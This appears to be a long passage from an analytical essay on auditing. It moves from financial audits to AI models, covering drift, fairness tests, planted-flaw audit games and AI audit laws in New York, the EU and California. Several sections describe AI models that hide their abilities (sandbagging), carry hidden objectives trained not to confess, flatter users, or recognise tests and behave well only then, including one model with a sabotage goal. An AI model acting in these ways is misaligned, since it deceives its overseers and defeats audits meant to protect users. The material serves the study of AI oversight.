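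But a check can have real effects even if it concentrates on paperwork. The Indonesian villages stole less when they expected an audit, and the engineers found the difference in the roads themselves. Criticism from inspectors also led audit firms to reject the controls of clients whose accounts were in fact wrong, which would not have happened if the inspections were only a ritual. Power describes well how audits go bad, but he does not establish that most of them have, and he says little about what would happen without them.

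It is most convincing where nobody ever compares the records with what they describe. Inspectors could make that comparison more often. For example, besides reading the auditor's files, they could write to the banks of a random sample of companies each year and compare the replies with the balances in the audited accounts.

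## What experiments on auditing AI models show

Unlike a company's accounts for 2025, an AI model may change after it has been audited. Most organisations that use AI models reach them over the internet through a provider, who can change or withdraw them. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and accepts the result as evidence for up to a year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether such a result would still be true at the end of that year.

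### Four models, one year later

Facchini had language models act as a venture capital fund. Each model read a pitch for a language-learning start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university changed. The names suggested a gender and one of six origins. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less famous (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). One full test of a model took 5,400 calls.

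In September 2025 Facchini tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large. All four gave more money to founders from elite universities. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the company hosting DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. For these three models, customers would have lost access before a one-year certificate expired. This is the study's firmest result, since it doesn't depend on statistics.

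The second round, in September 2026, covered GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and a successor to each of the four models. All of them favoured elite founders too. In October Facchini ran six models on six different pitches, and the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations.

But the form of the preference changed. The old DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor did so 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, the gap in amounts between the two groups fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have reported an improvement.

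GPT-4.1 also seemed to change, although Facchini requested the same dated version both times. Its preference for elite founders fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a preference for French over White American names disappeared. A joint test of Facchini's nine measured effects gives a p-value of 0.005. But if the sample is the 36 names instead of the thousands of calls, no single effect remains significant after a correction for nine tests. The evidence that a fixed version drifted is therefore weaker than the evidence that successors differ from earlier models.

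### Detecting drift from outside

A customer who cannot look inside a model can still repeat an old test and compare the answers. The prompts have to be exactly the same, and Facchini's files from the two years match byte for byte. The customer also needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, so Facchini tested GPT-4.1 again after five weeks. Its preference for elite founders moved by only 0.01, about a tenth of the change over the year. Its preference for women moved as much in five weeks as it had in a year, so the change over the year may have been noise.

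A single repeat gives little basis for judging whether a model has changed. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, and Facchini cannot say whether the model changed or its results vary that much between runs. An outsider also cannot tell what caused a change, because the provider might have replaced the model or only adjusted a safety filter or a default setting. The responses from 2025 included no record of which model had produced them.

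Facchini reviewed the public terms and documentation of six providers and found no contract that guaranteed a model would stay the same. Notice periods for retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both had a six-month policy but gave three months' notice for the models in the study. From 8 October 2026, Google answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash and disclosed this in a changelog.

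Facchini argues that a whole class of models shares the bias, probably because they learn from similar data, while the audit describes one model on one date. When the provider changes the model, the bias remains, but the audit is no longer evidence about the model in use. The customer is accountable for a system it doesn't control, and can't tell from the certificate that the audit is out of date.

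One remedy Facchini proposes is to audit a whole series of models for the same property. This would work for a bias they all share, but it would help little in finding a fault that is new in the latest model, which is what a safety auditor would worry about most. The other remedy, which seems better suited to safety, is to make providers announce changes, keep fixed versions stable and name the model in every response, so that a change triggers a new audit. Organisations that run a model on their own computers already control when it changes.

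The study covers a single task, and Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. But one such case is enough to show that a yearly audit can go out of date within the year.

### Betting against a fair model

An auditor who tests once a year will not notice a change until the next test, whereas a sequential test can run continuously. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues built one in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), using the same theorem as the BRAVO test for ballots. The auditor starts with a score of 1, bets on each result before seeing it, and stops when the score reaches 20.

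Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. An auditor checks applicants in pairs, one man and one woman, and keeps a score that starts at 1. If the model approves both or neither, the score doesn't change. If it approves only the man, the auditor multiplies the score by 1.2, and if it approves only the woman, by 0.8. If a model approves both groups at the same rate, the two multipliers are equally likely, and the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With the bank's model, three in five of the unequal pairs favour the man, and the auditor should expect to need about 300 pairs to reach 20. If the gap were five points instead of ten, it would take about 1,200 pairs, even with multipliers chosen to suit the smaller gap.

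In practice the auditor doesn't know the size of the gap or which group it favours, so Chugg and colleagues' method sets each stake using the results so far, which requires some extra pairs.

Researchers tried the betting method on data about credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. For comparison, they ran an ordinary statistical test after every batch of results and stopped at the first significant one. This flagged fair models as unfair far more often than intended. Correcting the ordinary test for repeated testing reduced the false alarms but made it slower than the betting method. In another experiment, they used a fair model for 400 steps and then switched to an unfair one. The betting method detected the switch and kept its guarantee against false alarms, which the corrected test did not always do. It may still miss unfairness that lasts only a short time.

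This guarantee limits a different error from the one in an election audit. BRAVO assumes at the start that the reported winner did not win, so officials who stop early have confirmed the result, and the 5% limit protects voters from a wrong outcome. Chugg and colleagues assume at the start that the model is fair, so an auditor who stops early has found it unfair, and the 5% limit protects the company from a false accusation. It does not limit the chance that an unfair model goes undetected because the auditor ran out of time or money.

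### Searching for the weakest group

A system can perform well on average and still handle one group of cases badly. An auditor who suspects this will want to follow up the first few mistakes, but ordinary statistical methods do not allow for that, because the sample is then no longer random. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) worked out what such an auditor can validly conclude.

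Their method tests two opposing claims. The first is that the model has no serious weak spot, meaning that every group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs meets a minimum standard. The second is that the auditor's search will find a weak spot within a set number of cases. The method keeps a score against each claim, and the audit ends when either score reaches 20. Wrong answers in the groups the auditor picks raise the score against the first claim. Once the auditor has used the set number of cases, right answers raise the score against the second claim, and the model passes if that score reaches 20.

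Zhou and colleagues applied this to software that uses a language model to extract facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. They set the standard at 83%, so an auditor who sampled at random and looked only at the average would have been satisfied. An auditor who knew which category was worst could sample only from it and bet on an agreement rate of 58%. Each wrong answer would then multiply the score by about 2.5 and each right one by 0.7, so about 17 answers would usually be enough to show that the category fell below the standard. The automated auditor in the experiment did not know the categories, but it learned from the text of the queries to concentrate on the weak ones.

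In a second experiment, the researchers simulated a model that answered science questions but did badly in chemistry. An auditor who knew this could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed the faulty model. The model had withstood those particular searches, so these passes were not statistical errors. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows that the model is sound everywhere only if the auditor would eventually find any weak group. They also prove that a valid test cannot usefully pass a model before the budget is spent.

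A couple of dozen well-chosen cases can prove that a fault exists, but not that there are none. A weak auditor will produce more clean reports than a strong one because it misses more faults.

### What ballots have and AI models lack

A manifest lists every batch of ballots in an election, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a model. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing inputs one at a time from a fixed pool that the auditor set aside beforehand. The pool serves as the manifest, but the conclusion applies only to inputs like those in the pool. If an auditor knows how the pool differs from the real users, Chugg and colleagues' method can correct for the difference by giving more weight to the kinds of people the pool underrepresents. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of request that is missing from the pool.

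Many AI decisions also have no separate record of the right answer to check them against, whereas a vote count can be checked against the marks voters made on their ballots. If a bank turns down a loan, for example, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

People may also disagree about what a correct result would be. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and a larger sample would not have settled which one mattered. Safety is even harder to define,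 and Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much safety research relies on recognising unsafe behaviour when it appears.

### Hunting for planted flaws

Researchers can check an audit against a known answer by planting the flaw themselves. In March 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective: to exploit weaknesses in the way its answers were graded. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found it. A human team can take such a test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested an AI agent on the same problem. The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and examine the model's internal workings. It solved the problem in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it became fixed on an early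 hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

None of these attempts included an innocent model, so they could not show how often auditors wrongly accuse one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. One team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify which models did, by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity.

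The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three innocent models of sandbagging. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, while coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also improved some of the innocent ones, so the auditors could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging.

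This was a hard test because the first team built the models to defeat the second, and one team of auditors is too few to give a reliable detection rate. But it shows that a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor might well succeed, even if the auditor had a lot of access.

Sheshadri and colleagues got better statistics by testing 56 versions of one language model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and the researchers had trained it not to confess. An AI agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each investigation, which counted as a success if any of them was right.

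| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model writing many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus reports from a general-purpose automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

More access did not reliably lead to better audits. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools for looking inside the model raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On the versions most strongly trained not to confess, the tools lowered it slightly. Some tools distracted the agent. The honesty tool, for example, often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those. In other cases the agent misread the right evidence. One model's planted behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic over a conversation, and reports on the model described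 this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

How the researchers planted the behaviour affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tools did. On average, the auditing agent succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest kind of model and 22% with the hardest. With the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which kind is more like a model that developed a fault by itself, though Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that faults planted by narrow training are easier to find than natural ones. But today's auditors may do considerably better than their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now well behind the best.

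### Many true findings and many false alarms

A recent experiment with a stronger auditor had a much higher success rate, though on a simpler problem. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using records from a trial of 19,435 patients. They then made three faulty copies of each model. One copy underestimated the risk for some group of patients, another treated a known danger as a benefit, and the third predicted a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could invent patients and see the model's predictions for them, but nothing else.

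The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 flaws, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. Each model had only 25 inputs, so the auditor could explore it far more thoroughly than anyone can explore a chatbot. The instructions also named the three types of problem to look for, and a simple program written to find those types found all 24 flaws.

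GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these described something real but tiny, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models with no planted flaw. A hospital that received such a list might spend weeks on trivial faults or learn to ignore it, as Siemens's auditors feared their colleagues would ignore alarms.

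In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw was the first item on the auditor's list. False alarms from AI auditors are easier to catch than most, because a program can check each report by querying the model again. Liu and Yang recommend that an AI auditor propose problems and a program test them before a person reads them. That seems sensible for flaws that are easy to define, but less useful for something like a hidden loyalty.

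Audits are also less likely to find faults that rarely appear. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce behaviours from the four steps of a real incident. One copy of an AI model invented scenarios to test another copy. The success rate varied greatly between steps, and the rarest behaviour took much more computing to reproduce. The testers had a description of what they were looking for, which nobody has before the first incident.

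Auditors of language models often rely on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent searched medical models for planted biases. It found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. The more often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias, the more often the agent found it by questioning the model (a correlation of 0.79). In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so auditors may not be able to rely on written reasoning for long.

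### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far depends on a model behaving the same way during an audit as it does at other times. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and can then behave differently. This evaluation awareness can make a test misleading even if the auditor does everything right.

In a transcript on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, an audited model with the planted goal of sabotaging the company was asked to release a model without authorisation. Its reasoning included the possibility that the situation was a test, in which case refusing would build trust, and it then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have recorded good behaviour. One transcript of a model with a planted goal shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in models that people use.

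A test can mislead auditors even if the model only sometimes recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases. An auditor who runs 300 random tests will almost certainly see at least one failure. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, the auditor has only about a 45% chance of seeing one. If all 300 tests come out clean, an auditor using the rule of three will put the failure rate below 1%, when it is actually 2%. Running more tests will not help if the model recognises all of them.

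Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. Their software recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The cars passed for years, and repeating the same test would have given the same result. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements made with portable equipment on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The research group that commissioned the tests had not suspected fraud and had expected the cars to be clean. Regulators then spent more than a year on further tests and questions before the company admitted what it had done.

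The road tests worked because the researchers measured the cars in real use. The closest equivalent for an AI model would be to examine a random sample of its real work afterwards, while protecting users' privacy. The model could not behave well only when tested, because any piece of work might be sampled. This should be a good way to find common faults, such as biased decisions or careless code. However, engineers testing exhaust can compare their measurements with a legal limit, while someone reviewing a model's work has to judge whether it is acceptable and may not recognise subtle sabotage.

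Real work will also rarely include the situations that matter most for safety. A car produces fumes on every journey, but a model may never have had the chance to do something catastrophic. Auditors have to stage such situations to see what the model would do, and these unusual requests may be the ones it is most likely to identify as tests.

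## AI audits in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check the software every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the software.

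The main number in each audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

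### Missing audits in New York

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each site, as a keen applicant might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

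The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it uses software in one of these ways, so two employers can use the same product and only one will need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that has no such software from one that is hiding it, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Election officials avoid this problem by listing every batch of ballots before they draw a sample, but New York has no list of the hiring software in use.

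The audits that employers posted looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some of these auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Those clients had good reason not to, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help anyone suing the employer, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. This pattern is consistent with employers publishing only favorable audits, but it does not prove that they do.

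Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit of hiring software published under New York City's law by November 2024 and found 116. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

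Many audits also left out applicants who had not stated their race or sex. Suppose that, among applicants who stated their sex, the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 men and 50 women leave the question blank, and the software selects 30 of these men and 15 of these women. The ratio across all applicants is 0.75, but the audit reports 0.9. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could often be hiding a breach of the four-fifths rule in this way.

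The required measure can be misleading even when the data are complete. If the software scores applicants, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median. But an employer with 1,000 applicants may interview only the top 20. If women made up half of the top 500 but almost none of the top 20, the audit would show no difference between men and women.

### One problem or seventeen

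The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by waiting for complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that it had received few. She added that the department was not an expert in AI and that the city had provided no new resources to make up for this, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025).

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, tested whether complaints about employers under New York City's AI hiring law were getting through. Auditors called the city's information line, posing as people with a complaint. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The lack of complaints was therefore very weak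 evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The Comptroller's December 2025 report also compared two reviews of the same 32 companies. City staff had reviewed the companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting.

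If all 17 violations were real and included the one the city found, the city's detection probability was about 6%. By the formula for imperfect checks given earlier, a yearly review with that probability would take 16.5 years on average to find a violation, even if it missed violations only at random. The department didn't use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

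Both reviews were active checks that differed in how carefully the reviewers looked, although this comparison is often cited as a contrast between complaints and active checking. The 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit, so neither review covered the employers that published none, where the worst violations may be.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and monitoring of the yearly audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it.

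Enforcement may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and names algorithmic decisions as an early priority. Penalties could matter if the city imposed them, because New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation.

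### Yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover a company's duties under the act, such as handling illegal content, explaining how its recommendation algorithms work, and reducing risks to elections and children. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous year. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises.

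The first reports came out in November 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services, KPMG audited TikTok, FTI Consulting audited X, and a smaller specialist firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. The auditors gave a separate opinion on each duty, and generally passed the platforms on most duties and failed them on some. Several well-known platforms received a negative overall opinion, because a single failure is enough to make it negative. A platform that fails then has a month to say how it will act on each recommendation or why it won't.

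These reports were much more informative than New York's, because they covered every designated company and included failures. Critics still objected that platforms were again choosing and paying their own auditors, an arrangement that had produced many false reports in Gujarat. They also objected that the act's most important duties are vague. It requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society, and without an agreed benchmark, auditors relied partly on the platforms' own definitions. Another objection was that some auditors gave no opinion on duties the European Commission was already investigating, so the audits left out areas where compliance was most in doubt.

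Only the Commission can decide that a platform has broken the act, and it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it imposed its first fine, €120 million on X, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. It had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits appeared, so the audits did not prompt it. They may, however, have led platforms to fix other problems quietly.

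### Outside testers at frontier developers

No law required comparable audits of frontier developers when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. They found that outside assessments were one-off "snapshots", and that companies often updated their systems without letting assessors check them again. Most assessors had only the access to a model that an ordinary customer has. They worked under confidential contracts, and companies had a large say in what the assessors tested, when they tested it and what they published. Few assessments covered how a company managed risk, as opposed to how its model behaved.

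Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This is direct evidence that outside checks can find faults that developers miss, although nobody has published a count of the faults that both the institutes and the developers missed.

In October 2025, METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared unredacted drafts. METR reviewed two more of the company's risk reports in the first half of 2026. In a May 2026 review, it concluded that a section on AI-driven research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other weaknesses, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

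For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might escape their control. Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and the company has since widened it.

Together, these reviews are more regular than the point-in-time reviews of 2025. They still happen only when a company invites them, so a company that dislikes its last review can choose not to request another.

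### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most detailed review so far examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A company whose models improve twice as fast has half as long to test each advance, so Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for such acceleration.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news summary, reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, and that it included about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data on test scores, computing and headcount. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided its models free for the work.

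METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives METR's main estimate as a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

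Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and in this case even a safety reason, but the public still has to take METR's word for what the evidence showed. METR had negotiated the right to say whether anything important was missing, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know how much of the conclusion rests on trust.

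In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold, which Anthropic had not said.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which differed on how much AI was speeding up research. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor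 of 1.97.

The public sentence may have been true, but it left out how close and uncertain the estimate was. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission. This case supports giving auditors access to unpublished documents more strongly than any general principle does, because testing the finished model would not have revealed what was left out.

Anthropic appears to have changed its position after the review. Five days after METR published it, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current models, so the review may not have caused the change.

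In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its own review had also found an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter meant to catch dangerous content (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Like the stuck safety valve, this fault had gone unnoticed, and the company revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risks because of it. With monthly checks that never missed a fault, such a gap would last about two weeks on average.

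### The flattery that users noticed first

User complaints sometimes reveal problems better than tests do. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them absurdly, and posted examples of it praising plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

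OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. According to its account of 2 May, the model did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns. It also thought that the update's greater use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training had contributed to the problem. People often approve of a flattering answer when they get it, but users objected once they could see the whole pattern.

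User complaints worked as an alarm because hundreds of millions of people used the model, the fault was visible in ordinary conversation, and OpenAI could restore the old version within a day. Few of the most worrying faults share these features. If an update had made the model slightly worse at recognising heart attacks in women, each user would have seen one reasonable-looking answer, and probably nobody would have complained.

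The case is also weaker evidence against checks than it first appears. Testing for flattery takes little effort, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such tests and would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. The testers learned what to look for from complaints, after some users had received bad advice for several days.

### Current duties

By December 2026, frontier developers had made voluntary commitments to the White House and had legal duties in the European Union and California. Duties in New York were due to begin in January 2027.

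| Rules | Who checks | How often | Access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company, an auditor it hires, and a committee of its board | No interval set | Whatever the company agrees with its auditor | None in law |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, outside evaluators and the European Commission | Before release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |
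| California's SB 53 | The developer | Before each new model; internal risks normally every three months | The state receives reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, reporting to a state office | Incidents within 72 hours | The state receives reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company controls and monitors its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.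 The design is sound on paper, and it includes a process for correcting the faults that audits find, which New York's hiring law lacks.

Nothing compels anyone to follow the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

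In December the companies agreed that each would hire an outside auditor and form its internal team by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each should also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

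Under these deadlines, the auditors could be in place a month before the standards they are to apply. That is harmless if they use the month to prepare. The larger problem is that each company adopts its own standards, then chooses and pays its auditor. A company could pass an audit against a very low standard, much as an employer in New York can comply while publishing a very poor impact ratio.

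The European rules have more force. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026. It presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

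A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to send the European Commission a report on each model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and to have qualified outside evaluators test it with enough access and time. They may skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search properly and find no qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that have not signed must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way.

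The Commission can evaluate a model itself, for example if its scientific advisers warn of a serious risk or a developer's documents are inadequate. The Commission's testing is therefore largely reactive. The developer and the evaluators it selects are responsible for routine checks.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its risks and disclose in it how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to involve any. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The final text omits an audit requirement that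 was in earlier drafts.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It applies to developers above the same revenue threshold as the California law and takes effect in January 2027, according to GLACIS's *US state AI laws·New York* (2026). It resembles the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. As signed, it does not require an outside audit either.

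Disclosure laws make lying riskier because a developer can be fined for publishing a false statement or ignoring its own framework, but only if someone discovers the violation. State officials who receive only a developer's summary are in the same position as members of the public who read Anthropic's August report, and neither law provides for an inspector to compare the summary with the company's internal records. Employees might make that comparison, and California's law protects those who report serious dangers, which makes it partly a fire-alarm system.

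The penalties also differ in size. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while a violation in California would cost at most $1 million, or about ten minutes' revenue. A fine that small will not deter a company that expects to gain from breaking the rule, however likely it is to be caught, though bad publicity might. Whitford (2026) reports in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* that US state and federal lawmakers were already proposing to add third-party auditors in August 2026.

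## Proposals for continuous checks on AI developers

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) collects plans for outside assessment of AI from state and federal lawmakers, the White House and AI companies. The fullest proposal is still the one Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. They want auditors to examine the whole company and keep checking it for as long as it builds frontier models.

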